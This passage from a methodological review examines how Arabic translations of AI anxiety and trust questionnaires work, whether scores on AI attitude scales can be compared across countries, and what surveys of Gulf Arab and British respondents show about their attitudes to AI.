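Researchers in Jordan and Iraq have used Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale in Arabic, but apparently in different versions. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns* describes a 21-item version for Jordanian students of engineering and information technology. Its four parts (performance, social impact, job displacement and interaction with AI) only partly match those of the original scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among University of Technology Students*, Abd and Khunaisir gave a 20-item version to 400 students in Iraq. Total scores from the two studies can't be compared without knowing which questions each group answered.

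*Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* used new items written for people who use AI in academic work. The researchers asked faculty members and graduate students at Taif University what worried them, and turned the answers into 23 statements, of which they kept 20. Among 219 respondents, 85 per cent of them graduate students, they found four kinds of worry: inaccurate results, accidental plagiarism, missing university guidelines and the loss of research skills. The model fitted fairly well (CFI and TLI 0.96, RMSEA 0.08).

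None of these worries appears in the ATAI. A translated scale can show how Arab respondents react to worries that German newspapers discussed, but it can't reveal worries its items leave out. Locally written items solve that problem, but there are no British or Chinese scores to compare them with. A questionnaire with a common core and a few local items would cover local worries and still allow comparison between countries. The Taif researchers left invariance tests to later studies. Anyone who reuses their scale should ask them for the questionnaire, because two of the published English items are identical.

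### What translation into Arabic can change

Arabic questionnaires almost always use the formal written language, which people learn at school but don't speak at home. In Barajeeh and colleagues' version, "they will destroy humankind" begins with *satudammir*, where *sa-* marks the future. In conversation, an Egyptian would use *ha-*, a Lebanese person *rah* and a Moroccan *ghadi*. A graduate can easily understand the formal sentence, but it sounds more like a news headline than something a person might say about their own feelings. It might lead people to report what they have heard about AI instead of what they feel.

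Using dialects would create other problems. Many Kuwaitis would find a Moroccan version hard to follow, and researchers would need to show that the dialect versions were equivalent. Formal Arabic at least gives everyone the same text. It mainly disadvantages people with little schooling, and the existing samples contain hardly any of them. Only nine of the 249 people who answered the language-model scales had stopped at secondary school.

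Grammatical gender affects only some items in Arabic. First-person verbs are the same for men and women, so *athiqu biha* ("I trust them") suits both. An item such as "I am afraid of AI", from the ATTARI-12, is harder to translate because the usual adjective is *kha'if* for a man and *kha'ifa* for a woman. Instructions such as "think of your primary LLM" also need a masculine or feminine verb. Translators can print both forms, rephrase the sentence or use the masculine for everyone. Tests of invariance between men and women are particularly useful in Arabic because they might detect whether the masculine form makes women answer differently.

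Grammatical gender also affects what a pronoun seems to refer to. Arabic uses a feminine singular pronoun for plural things, so "them" in the general scale becomes *-ha*, literally "her". The personal scale uses the masculine *-hi* or *-hu* because the word for "model" is masculine, but so is "artificial intelligence". "I trust it" could therefore refer to the respondent's own chatbot or to AI as a whole, and only the instruction above the items shows which is meant. The English "it" is similarly ambiguous, though no more so.

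The choice of words for fear and trust matters more. *Khawf* is ordinary fear, *qalaq* is worry or anxiety, *ru'b* is terror, and *khashya* is apprehension, often with religious overtones. The Arabic language-model scales translate "I fear them" as *ash'uru bil-khawf minha*, "I feel fear of them". English speakers can say they fear something when they only expect it to turn out badly, but the Arabic sentence describes an emotion. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but feels calm about it might agree with the English item and reject the Arabic one.

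For trust, the translators chose the verb related to *thiqa*, which means confidence in a person, an institution or a thing. Another possible translation, *i'timad*, means reliance and can also mean dependence. A student who depends on a chatbot for coursework but doubts its answers might score high if the item used *i'timad* and low if it used *thiqa*. Ashour and colleagues asked about reliability, confidence and dependability in separate items, which makes their trust score less sensitive to any single word.

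Kerbage and colleagues suggest that fear may have social and religious dimensions in Arab societies that scales from elsewhere miss. They mention *qadar*, the Islamic belief in divine predestination, and *rida*, the calm acceptance of God's will, both of which could affect how people judge an uncertain technology. This is plausible, but their data don't test it because they measured fear with a translated American scale and didn't measure religious belief.

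### How well the translators checked their work

The checks behind the Arabic questionnaires vary a good deal.

| Questionnaire | Who produced the wording | Back-translation | Trial with respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scales (Barajeeh and colleagues) | One author, revised by another | By an outside academic | 37 people |
| GAAIS (Salem and colleagues) | The lead researcher | By a translator | 31 students |
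| AI Anxiety Scale, Jordan | Bilingual experts | Independent | Interviews with 5 students, trial with 40 |
| Trust in AI (Ashour and colleagues) | Adapted and new items, reviewed by 11 experts | None | 30 people |
| Anxiety in academic work, Taif | New items, reviewed by 10 experts | Not needed | 15 people |

Back-translation catches plain mistakes, such as a missing "many" in the item about job losses, but it is poor at catching differences in strength or tone. A competent translator will probably turn *ash'uru bil-khawf minha* back into "I fear them" or "I feel afraid of them", and either version looks close enough to the original to pass. A stiff, literal translation may even pass more easily than a natural one, because the original English wording is easier to guess from it. The English text of the language-model scales was itself an adaptation of a translation from German.

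Interviews address the problem more directly. A researcher can ask someone to explain in dialect what "I trust it" means, which product they had in mind and why they chose a 6. Of the studies in the table, only the Jordanian one describes interviews like this, and it interviewed five students, too few to cover even one country. High clarity ratings from a panel of professors can't replace these interviews, because professors are unlikely to struggle with formal Arabic.

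Careful translation doesn't guarantee that a scale keeps the same emphasis, either. *Reading Anxiety in Arabic University Students* compared an Arabic version of an American scale with the original and found high reliability among 226 students. But the loadings suggested that the Arabic version measured a somewhat different worry, which had more to do with reading aloud in front of other people.

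Testing bilingual respondents can hide such differences. Prolific's website is in English, so many people who answered the Arabic language-model scales probably read English well and may have first learned terms such as "large language model" in English. If they translated the items back into English in their heads, their answers would resemble British ones more closely than the answers of people who read only Arabic would.

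Researchers could also measure the effect of translation by giving the same bilinguals both versions a few weeks apart, in random order, and comparing each person's answers. If answers to an item had a standard deviation of 2.5 and the two versions correlated at 0.8, the margin of error for the effect of language would be about 0.2 points with 200 people, compared with 0.5 if two separate groups of 200 each answered one version. Bilinguals may still answer differently from other Arabs, and a language can bring different norms to mind. But if the same people's answers to the Arabic and English versions of "I fear artificial intelligence" differed by one point, it would be hard to attribute the gap to a difference in how afraid they were.

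## Can average scores be compared between countries?

Researchers have tested only a few AI scales for comparability between countries, and the results don't show a simple divide between Western and non-Western countries. Average scores on the AIAS-4 weren't comparable among Poland, Britain and the United States. A scale of people's confidence in learning to use AI passed the same kind of test in 12 countries on six continents. Neither study included an Arab country.

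### The AIAS-4 in Poland, Britain and the United States

Talik and colleagues added 511 Poles to the 230 Britons and 300 Americans from Grassini's original study. The four items formed one factor in each country. Requiring equal loadings across countries made the model fit worse, and also requiring equal intercepts made it fit much worse.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 1.000 | 0.000 |
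| Equal loadings | 0.997 | 0.031 |
| Equal loadings except for one item | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.975 | 0.067 |

The item with the unequal loading was "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". Talik and colleagues suggest that it measures a separate attitude, because the other three items concern the respondent's own life, work and future use of AI. Translation is a simpler explanation. The printed Polish version adds a second phrase after a slash, meaning "brings benefits to humanity", and someone can agree that AI brings benefits without thinking it is positive overall.

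But the item on humanity isn't the main reason why the averages can't be compared, as the average answers show.

| Item (1–10) | Poland | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |
| Average of the four | 5.46 | 5.48 | 6.16 |

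Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three of the items, including the one on humanity, but 1.3 points higher on future use. Chance could explain a difference of only about 0.2 points between these gaps, but they differ by 0.8. Without the item on future use, the gap in overall averages would shrink from 0.7 to 0.5 points. Poles and Britons had almost the same overall average, but Poles scored higher on two items and Britons on the other two.

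Recruitment may explain much of this. The Britons and Americans came from Prolific, whose members do paid tasks online. The Poles came from a research company's panel, were about seven years older on average, and often lived in the countryside. People who earn money online have more reason than most to expect to use AI, whatever they think of it.

The published test probably overstates the problem slightly. The final model has 17 degrees of freedom, but requiring only equal loadings and intercepts would give 15. The software probably also forced the average attitude to be the same in all three countries, so Americans' generally higher scores counted as misfit. Correcting this probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because the item on future use would still stand out.

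If the third country had been Egypt instead of Poland, many readers would have attributed the same result to Arab culture. Differences in intercepts between an Arab and a Western sample are therefore evidence of a cultural divide only if they are clearly greater than those between Western samples.

### Why did another scale pass in 12 countries?

In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues tested five statements about people's confidence that they can understand, learn and apply new AI technologies. They collected 20,173 responses and used 13,796 of them to compare 12 countries. The rest came from extra Finnish surveys. Seven of the countries are in Europe (Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Portugal), and the others are the United States, Brazil, South Africa, Japan and Australia.

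The CFI was 0.989 when only the structure had to be the same across groups, 0.988 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.979 when the intercepts did too. The last drop, 0.009, was just within the limit of 0.010. The RMSEA was 0.109 even before the researchers required equal loadings or intercepts, which is above the relaxed limit of 0.10 they had adopted because they were comparing so many groups.

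The contrast with the AIAS-4 is partly due to the choice of criteria. With equal intercepts, the two scales had almost the same CFI, 0.979 and 0.975. (Their RMSEA values aren't comparable, because the two teams' software calculates the index differently for several groups.) The AIAS-4's CFI dropped more because it started at a perfect 1.000, which Talik and colleagues reached after letting the errors of two items correlate. A scale that fits well to begin with can therefore fail a rule about the change in fit more easily.

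The similarity of the five statements also helped. Each begins "I'm confident in my ability to", so a translation of "confident" that sounds boastful would lower all five answers together, and the test would not detect it. Average answers ranged from 3.9 out of 7 in Japan to 5.7 in Brazil. The gap could reflect a real difference in confidence, but Japanese people also tend to avoid agreeing with statements, while Latin Americans tend to agree. Oksanen and colleagues add that their Brazilian and South African samples were somewhat better educated and had better access to technology than the general population of those countries.

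Questions about one's own skills may carry over between countries better than questions about society. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) reports that a scale of digital media and information literacy had equal loadings and intercepts in the United States and Singapore (the CFI fell by 0.008 at the last step), and Hobeika's AI literacy scale passed in four Arab countries. But the AIAS-4 item that stood out most, on future use, is also about the respondent, so asking about "me" instead of "humanity" is evidently not enough to make an item comparable.

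Sample design probably matters at least as much. Oksanen and colleagues surveyed all 12 countries in October and November 2024, using the same questionnaire and two panel companies. They also compared five Finnish samples that answered in the same language, some drawn from all adults and some only from workers. Requiring equal intercepts across the Finnish samples lowered the CFI by 0.006, two thirds of the fall across the 12 countries. Changes in CFI from different models are only roughly comparable, but this suggests that differences in recruitment and setting can produce much of the apparent difference between nations.

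To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give both kinds of scale to the same people. Oksanen and colleagues came close in their 12-country survey, which included four favourable items from the GAAIS. They report that these items were highly reliable in every country, but they tested invariance only for the confidence scale. Running the same test on the GAAIS items, using the existing data, would show whether scores on these items are as comparable across countries as confidence scores.

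### Other tests of attitudes and trust

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey about military AI, comes closer to the subject of attitudes. It covered 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Loadings were similar enough across the nine countries, but one factor failed the test of equal intercepts because CFI fell by 0.015. Two other factors were borderline, with a fall of 0.009, which Oksanen and colleagues counted as a pass in their study.

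The study's main findings don't depend on equal intercepts. People who saw more benefits in AI were more supportive of its military use, and in every country people were least willing to accept fully autonomous lethal force. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may regard dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. A habit of agreeing with statements could also produce this result, even with equal loadings.

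In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) modelled people's willingness to delegate socially important roles to AI, using answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries. Equal loadings would be enough to compare how strongly beliefs about AI predict that willingness in different countries, but ranking the countries would also require equal intercepts.

There is less evidence for the most commonly used scales. The only direct comparison of the ATAI between countries, covering Germany, China and Britain, found unequal intercepts. Researchers have mostly tested translations of the GAAIS and ATTARI-12 within one country, comparing men with women or one academic discipline with another. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version* nevertheless concludes from a comparison of lighter and heavier users in China that its two language-model scales have "cross-cultural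 applicability".

Ashour and colleagues found equal loadings and intercepts for trust in AI across Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but the respondents' answers were suspiciously even, which makes the result doubtful. All respondents also read the same Arabic text, so the test can't reveal a mistranslation. The researchers have published the Arabic items with English translations, so another team could put the same questions to a British sample.

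### How much can a ranking change?

*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed answers from about 69,500 people in 68 countries and regions. The questionnaire covered four dimensions of trustworthiness, including competence, benevolence and openness. Loadings were similar across countries, but requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.029. The test for equal intercepts failed even among the 24 countries where the model fitted best.

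Yang and Ma then used alignment, which estimates national averages while allowing some loadings and intercepts to differ. In their main weighted analysis of all 68 countries, they could align only benevolence and openness. On those two dimensions, 62 countries ranked differently than in the original study.

These changes in rank were mostly small. The typical country moved three places, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.97. Most of the movement came from dropping two of the dimensions. Dropping them without any alignment also changed 62 ranks, whereas aligning the two that remained changed 36, typically by one place. Many countries have nearly the same average, so a tiny change in score can swap their ranks.

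| Country | Original rank | Two dimensions, aligned | Three dimensions, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 22 | 16 |
| Morocco | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| South Korea | 50 | 61 | 46 |
| Kazakhstan | 67 | 68 | 68 |

Egypt ranks above Britain in every version, so the failed test gives little reason to doubt that Egypt had more trust in scientists, though it makes the size of the gap uncertain. The four-dimension model also fitted the Egyptian answers (CFI 0.983) better than the British ones (0.962), so a questionnaire does not necessarily work worse in an Arab sample.

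For some countries, weighting the sample affected rank far more than alignment did. Yang and Ma calculated averages with and without weights that match each sample to the population by age, sex and education. On the two aligned dimensions, Morocco ranked 28th with weights and 42nd without them, while Ethiopia ranked 66th with weights and 37th without. Unrepresentative samples are therefore probably a bigger concern than unequal intercepts when ranking countries on AI attitudes.

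### Why single questions can't be tested

Researchers can't test for invariance when a poll asks only one question about AI. If Egyptians average 7 and Britons 5, the attitude may differ by two points, the intercept may differ by two points, or both may differ by one. A single question can have unequal intercepts, just as a scale can, but researchers can't detect them from the answers. With several items, they can at least check whether all of them show a similar gap.

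Background checks only slightly strengthen the case for comparing countries. Flanders and Nungsari checked whether timing had affected answers to the World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Interviews took place in 2024 in 16 of the 24 countries and in 2025 in the other eight, and the date had almost no correlation with the share of favourable answers (−0.08). But each country was surveyed only once, so the effect of timing can't be separated from other differences between countries. Flanders and Nungsari also state that their checks don't show that the question works the same way in every language.

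Comparing different surveys of the same country is more informative. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) did this for political attitudes and found that results from different survey programmes disagreed. The Indonesian results on AI, hopeful in one survey and worried in another, give similar reason for caution.

Some large AI surveys do allow a proper invariance test. The Melbourne study measures willingness to trust AI with seven combined questions, and its 47 countries include Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Running the test on those answers would be the quickest way to learn whether the gap between Arab and British respondents depends on particular questions.

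### What the evidence allows now

Some comparisons need much less than equal intercepts.

| Comparison | What it requires | Evidence on AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses of AI people in one country prefer | Questions that people there understand | Military uses in nine countries |
| Men and women, or graduates and others, in one country | Equal loadings and intercepts for those groups | Several scales, including the GAAIS among Saudi students |
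| Whether acceptance predicts AI use equally strongly in two countries | Equal loadings in both countries | Three of the four AIAS-4 items; the ATAI in Germany, China and Britain, with a poorly fitting model |
| Which of two countries scores higher | A large gap in the same direction on every item, and similar samples | Americans above Poles on the AIAS-4, though recruitment differed |
| How far apart two countries are | Equal loadings and intercepts, and similar samples | Confidence in learning AI in 12 countries, narrowly |

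*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* recommends using national scores on social liberalism to rank countries, not as measurements. This is sensible for AI attitudes too, but only when countries' scores are far apart. Poland and Britain would swap places on the AIAS-4 if researchers dropped the item on future use. Ranking also does not correct for a national tendency to choose high numbers, which raises scores on every item.

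### Designing a sound Arab–Western test

A study of one Arab and one British sample could show that intercepts differ, but probably not why. A better study would survey Egypt and Jordan in Arabic, Britain and the United States in English, and Germany in German, the ATAI's original language. If an item works differently in both Arab countries but alike in the other three, the Arabic wording may be the cause. Bilinguals who answer both the Arabic and English versions could then confirm this. If Egypt differs from Jordan as much as from Britain, neither the translation nor a shared Arab culture is a good explanation. Comparing Britain with Germany would show how much misfit to expect between Western countries.

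Research on psychological needs offers a precedent for the Arab side of this design. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration* describes a study of 1,082 students in Oman, Saudi Arabia, Palestine, Qatar and Jordan, intended to test invariance across the five countries. However, its groups ranged from 138 to 240 people, and tests on groups that small can easily miss modest differences in intercepts.

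The questionnaire should keep the five ATAI items, so that the results can be compared with earlier studies, and add at least two more for acceptance, because the current two are too few to show which one is causing a problem. Some of the new items should be reverse-worded, but they need to be tested in Arabic first. Ali, Al-Dossary and colleagues (2026), in *The Arabic Control Attitudes Scale-Revised*, found that negatively worded items threatened the validity of an Arabic scale on another subject, and they fixed this with a five-item version.

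Before the survey, interviewers should ask perhaps 20 people in each country, including some with little schooling, how they understand each item. They should return to any item that the statistical test later flags, because researchers can't tell from the test what went wrong.

Random samples of each country's population would be best. If the budget allows only online panels, researchers should set the same quotas for age, sex, education and AI use in every country, and add face-to-face interviews in Egypt and Jordan to reach people who are offline. All surveys should run in the same few weeks, since news about AI can change opinions quickly.

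The number of people needed depends on the smallest intercept difference that matters. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

people per country = 2 × (2.8 × SD / difference)²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the gap between one person's answers to two items. If SD is 2.5 points, detecting a half-point difference requires about 400 people per country, and detecting a 0.3-point difference requires about 1,100. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 people per country is a reasonable minimum for the half-point target. The samples should be the same size, because a lack of invariance can go undetected when group sizes are unequal.

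Researchers should publish their limits for acceptable changes in fit before they see the data, and let average attitudes differ between countries when they test the intercepts. The invariance test can't detect a habit of choosing high numbers, so anchoring vignettes would help. The results should include every item's average in every country, and the national gap calculated from raw scores, with each item left out in turn, and after alignment. Suppose Egyptians score one point higher than Britons on acceptance. If the gap stays between 0.8 and 1.2 points whichever item the researchers drop, the choice of items matters little, but if it ranges from zero to two, the one-point gap mainly reflects which questions they happened to ask.

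## How do Arab and British attitudes toward AI differ?

Researchers comparing the two groups directly have found Arabs more favourable to AI than Britons, often by more than half a standard deviation. Most of their papers come from one network, centred on Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, Bournemouth University in England and Ulm University in Germany. The Arab respondents all lived in the Gulf. The three most detailed papers compare scores without testing whether the questionnaires worked the same way in both groups.

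### Nine papers, two surveys

At least nine papers from this network compare Arabs with Britons, but they draw on only two surveys.

*Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors* (Liebherr, Babiker et al., 2025) studied 281 people from each group. *The Interplay of Self-Efficacy, Well-Being, and Competency* (Naiseh, Babiker et al., 2025) clearly describes the same people, because it reports the same ages, education, jobs and average well-being scores. Three other papers have the same group sizes and almost certainly the same respondents: *Attitude Towards AI* (Babiker, Alshakhsi et al., 2025), *Motivation, Concerns, and Attitudes Towards AI* (Rahman, Babiker and Ali, 2025), and *Social Media Vs. Users' Wellbeing and the Role of Personal Factors* (Cemiloglu, Alshakhsi et al., 2025).

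In the second survey, 316 Britons and 323 Gulf Arabs answered questions about imaginary AI systems. The main report is Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues (2025), *Designing AI to foster acceptance*. An earlier conference abstract by Alshakhsi, Babiker and colleagues summarises it. Two other papers use groups of the same sizes: Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, and Rahman, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2026), *Personality Traits vs. AI Attitudes, Ethics, and Well-Being*.

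| | Well-being survey: UK | Well-being survey: Gulf | Scenario survey: UK | Scenario survey: Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 281 | 281 | 316 | 323 |
| Women (%) | 55 | 50 | 70 | 54 |
| Average age | 35 | 32 | 41 | 33 |
| Has or is studying for a degree (%) | 54 | 82 | 52 | 80 |

Both surveys recruited paid members of the same online panel, TGM, between late October and mid-December 2023. Some people may have answered both, but not everyone did, because the first survey had 126 British men and the second only 96. Respondents had to use AI or be familiar with it, and to identify culturally as British or Arab. The researchers wrote the questionnaires in English, translated them into Arabic and checked them by back-translation. The published tables don't show how many Arab respondents lived in each Gulf country.

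### How large are the gaps?

The PERMA Profiler is a general well-being questionnaire covering positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Liebherr and colleagues adapted it by adding an introduction that asked people how often they had each feeling when they thought about AI, both their own use of it and its place in society. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Naiseh and colleagues added two statements, "I have a positive attitude toward artificial intelligence" and its negative counterpart. The last column below gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means in standard deviations.

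| Measure | UK | Gulf | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI well-being, overall | 5.95 | 7.42 | 0.84 |
| Negative emotion linked to AI | 4.23 | 3.62 | −0.28 |
| Loneliness linked to AI | 4.35 | 3.82 | −0.18 |
| Positive attitude to AI | 3.17 | 3.88 | 0.74 |
| Negative attitude to AI | 2.80 | 2.24 | −0.50 |
| Self-rated competency with AI (1–6) | 4.08 | 4.35 | 0.26 |
| Confidence in handling everyday life (1–5) | about 3.55 | 4.35 | 0.90 |

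A d of 0.84 means a randomly chosen Gulf respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen Briton about 72 per cent of the time. The gap in loneliness was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

The last row gives corrected figures because Naiseh and colleagues' paper appears to contain an error. It reports that Britons were more confident in everyday life (the paper's measure of self-efficacy) than Gulf Arabs, at 4.35 against 4.00. But the paper's separate averages for men and women imply about 3.55 for Britons and 4.35 for Gulf Arabs, and only those figures fit the reported effect size of 0.90.

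The largest gap in the table, in everyday confidence, therefore doesn't concern AI. Gulf respondents may really be more confident, or they may rate themselves more generously on many subjects. Either could raise the AI well-being score, because its questions ask how people feel while thinking of AI, and a cheerful person may report feeling cheerful whatever they think of AI. In both groups, this score correlated at least as strongly with everyday confidence (0.44 in the UK, 0.51 in the Gulf) as with a positive attitude to AI (0.40 and 0.51).

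A rough estimate from these correlations is that if Britons had been as confident as Gulf respondents, the gap in AI well-being would shrink from 0.84 to about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap in positive attitude would shrink much less, from 0.74 to about 0.55, because positive attitude is only weakly related to confidence. Cemiloglu and colleagues also found that Arabs rated the effect of social media on their well-being more highly than Britons did, which is another reason to be wary of the AI well-being figure.

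The two attitude statements are better evidence. A national habit of agreeing would raise scores on both, but Gulf respondents agreed more with the positive statement and less with the negative one than British respondents did. Subtracting the negative score from the positive score cancels out such a habit, and the difference is still 1.64 for the Gulf and 0.37 for Britain. A tendency to choose the ends of the scale could widen this gap, but it would also make answers more spread out, and the spread was about the same in both groups.

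Responses to the same two statements also help test whether Arab respondents' acceptance and fear only look separate because some people agree with everything. Positive and negative attitudes correlated at −0.87 in Britain and −0.74 in the Gulf. Under the earlier formula, a correlation of −0.74 requires the tendency to agree to have a variance of 0.15 or less, half the value in the earlier examples. With that limit, the correlation of −0.37 between acceptance and fear on the Arabic language-model scale would imply a true correlation no stronger than about −0.58, so the two would still be far from exact opposites. This is only suggestive, because the Gulf figure comes from different respondents, and people who see two plainly contradictory statements may take care to answer consistently.

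Comparing averages requires equal intercepts, and none of this shows that they are equal. A single statement is not enough to test this, and for the well-being questionnaire there is some sign that even the loadings differ. Within each of its five parts, Gulf answers were less consistent than British ones (alphas of 0.59 to 0.87 against 0.69 to 0.89), but across the whole questionnaire they were more consistent (0.92 against 0.87). Gulf respondents may have distinguished less between the five kinds of well-being. It is reasonable to conclude that the Gulf panel members were more favourable to AI than the British ones, but not that the gap is 0.74 or 0.84 standard deviations.

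### Could the samples explain the gap?

Differences in education are too small to explain the 0.71-point gap in positive attitude. The share of people with or studying for a degree was 28 percentage points higher in the Gulf group of the well-being survey. To produce the whole gap, people with or studying for a degree would have to be about 2.5 points more positive than everyone else, on an item with a standard deviation of about 1.

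Age is an even weaker explanation, since it had almost no correlation with positive attitude in either group (−0.03 and −0.02). Age and gender might matter a little in the scenario survey, where the age difference between the groups was much larger, at nearly eight years, and the British group had far more women.

Recruitment is harder to rule out. People who join a paid online panel in Kuwait may differ from other Kuwaitis more than British panel members differ from other Britons. Data cleaning may have added to the problem. Liebherr and colleagues excluded outliers, which they defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of answers) beyond the quartiles. If they applied this rule to each group's well-being scores separately, a Gulf respondent who scored 2 would probably count as an outlier but a Briton with the same score would not, so the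 rule would remove some of the Gulf's few sceptics.

The Gulf countries are also an unusual part of the Arab world. The researchers chose them for their shared values, political stability and rapid digital development, which are good reasons to expect favourable views of AI. The inclusion rules for the well-being survey, as Liebherr and colleagues describe them, would admit an Egyptian or Lebanese person working in the Gulf. The results are therefore not a comparison between Britons and Arabs in general.

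These respondents had an Arabic questionnaire, so answering in a second language is less of a concern than it was for the Arabic speakers recruited through Prolific. But Naiseh and colleagues point out that "artificial intelligence" has more than one Arabic translation, each with its own associations. An appealing term could make people agree more with the positive statement and less with the negative one, so subtracting one score from the other would not remove its effect.

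### What predicts attitudes in each group

Studying who likes AI within each group places fewer demands on a questionnaire than comparing the groups' average scores. If the scale works in each group, it can show that anxious people are less favourable toward AI in both places. Showing that anxiety is *more* strongly linked to attitudes in one place also requires equal loadings, meaning that each question is related to the underlying attitude equally strongly in both groups.

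Babiker and colleagues asked about belief in conspiracy theories, explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output) and locus of control. People with an internal locus of control think their own actions shape their lives, while those with an external one give more weight to outside forces. In both groups, people with an internal locus were more accepting of AI, as were those who considered explanations important and thought them available. Conspiracy believers, people with an external locus and people who thought explanations were lacking were more fearful. These findings don't require invariance between the groups, but a single survey can't establish causation. People who already fear AI, for example, may be less inclined to believe that its explanations are any good.

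The evidence that predictors differ between the groups is weaker. Liebherr and colleagues predicted AI well-being from ten characteristics at once, which together explained 34 per cent of its variation in Britain and 49 per cent in the Gulf. The table shows the standardised coefficients of the six that were significant in at least one group.

| Predictor | UK | Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.27 | −0.23 |
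| Agreeableness | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Competency with AI | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Internal locus of control | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The researchers stress that extraversion and conscientiousness were significant only among Arabs, and suggest that sociable people in a collectivist culture get more from AI communication tools. But a coefficient can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two coefficients don't differ significantly. Judging by the published test statistics, chance could easily account for the differences between the groups in extraversion and conscientiousness. Only the differences in agreeableness and internal locus of control are clearly larger than chance would easily explain, and with ten comparisons even those two are uncertain.

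The scenario survey is a partial check on these results. Rahman and colleagues found that agreeable people in both groups were more favourable toward AI, so the clearest difference in the table did not recur. Openness mattered more in Britain, though it had predicted almost nothing in the well-being survey. Conscientiousness again mattered more among Arabs. Neuroticism and internal locus of control predicted attitudes in the same direction in both surveys.

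Naiseh and colleagues' account of confidence has a similar problem. They propose that confident people become more competent with AI and therefore like it more. They call this "full mediation" in Britain and partial mediation in the Gulf, because the remaining direct link between confidence and positive attitude was significant only in the Gulf. But the direct link was nearly the same size in both places, at 0.106 (p = 0.060) in Britain and 0.138 (p = 0.018) in the Gulf.

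### Women and men

Babiker and colleagues found that British women reported more fear of AI and less acceptance of it than British men, while the Arab sample showed no such difference. Rahman, Babiker and Ali also found that gender and age mattered more for acceptance in Britain, but they almost certainly analysed the same respondents, so their result is not independent confirmation.

In Naiseh and colleagues' figures for the single statements, British women scored 0.33 standard deviations lower than men on positive attitude and 0.25 higher on negative attitude. In the Gulf the differences were 0.09 and 0.01. Age doesn't explain the British result, because the women were almost seven years younger than the men on average, which should, if anything, have made them more favourable.

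Comparing gender gaps between countries is safer than comparing national averages. If the Arabic wording lowered everyone's fear score by a point, the gap between Gulf men and women would stay the same. The comparison still assumes that each item works the same way for men and women within each country, and that a given difference in attitude produces the same difference in answers in both languages.

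These data show a gender gap in Britain and no clear one in the Gulf, but the sample is too small to show that the two gaps differ. The British gap in positive attitude was 0.26 points larger than the Gulf one, with a margin of error of about 0.3, and the result for negative attitude was similar. Even if the gaps do differ, recruitment could be the reason, because Gulf women who join an online panel and know about AI may be less typical of women in their countries than the British women are of theirs.

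### A chatbot with and without a way out

In the scenario survey, respondents imagined contacting their internet provider through an advanced AI agent. Alshakhsi and colleagues varied whether respondents could choose a human agent, perhaps after a wait, or had to start with the AI. They also varied whether respondents knew of others who had used the AI successfully. Everyone rated all four combinations in random order.

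Seven questions followed each scenario. Five covered trust, well-being, pleasant feelings, positive change and willingness to recommend the system, and the researchers averaged them into a benefits score that could range from 0.6 to 8.4. The other two, on risk and ethics, gave a concerns score from 0.5 to 8.

| Human available | Others have used it | Benefits: UK | Benefits: Gulf | Concerns: UK | Concerns: Gulf |
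|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.12 | 5.50 | 5.08 | 4.51 |
| No | Yes | 4.22 | 6.06 | 4.30 | 4.39 |
| Yes | No | 4.58 | 6.45 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.24 | 6.81 | 3.78 | 3.86 |

Gulf respondents rated a chatbot's benefits higher than Britons did in all four scenarios, by about 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations. They gave an untried chatbot with no human alternative a higher benefits score (5.50) than Britons gave a proven one with a human alternative (5.24). The two groups' concerns scores were almost the same, except when the chatbot was untried and had no human alternative. In that scenario, Britons scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

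In both groups, a human alternative raised the benefits score more than other people's experience did, and having both raised it most. This result doesn't depend on measurement invariance between the groups, because it compares each person's ratings with that same person's other ratings. But respondents read an explanation of both features before seeing the scenarios, so many could probably guess which version was supposed to be better.

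In Alshakhsi and colleagues' study, knowing that others had used the chatbot lowered British concerns by 0.78 points but Gulf concerns by only 0.12, which was not significant. It also raised the benefits score by 1.09 points in Britain and 0.56 in the Gulf. These results are evidence against their argument that collectivist Gulf societies rely more on other people's experience to judge risk.

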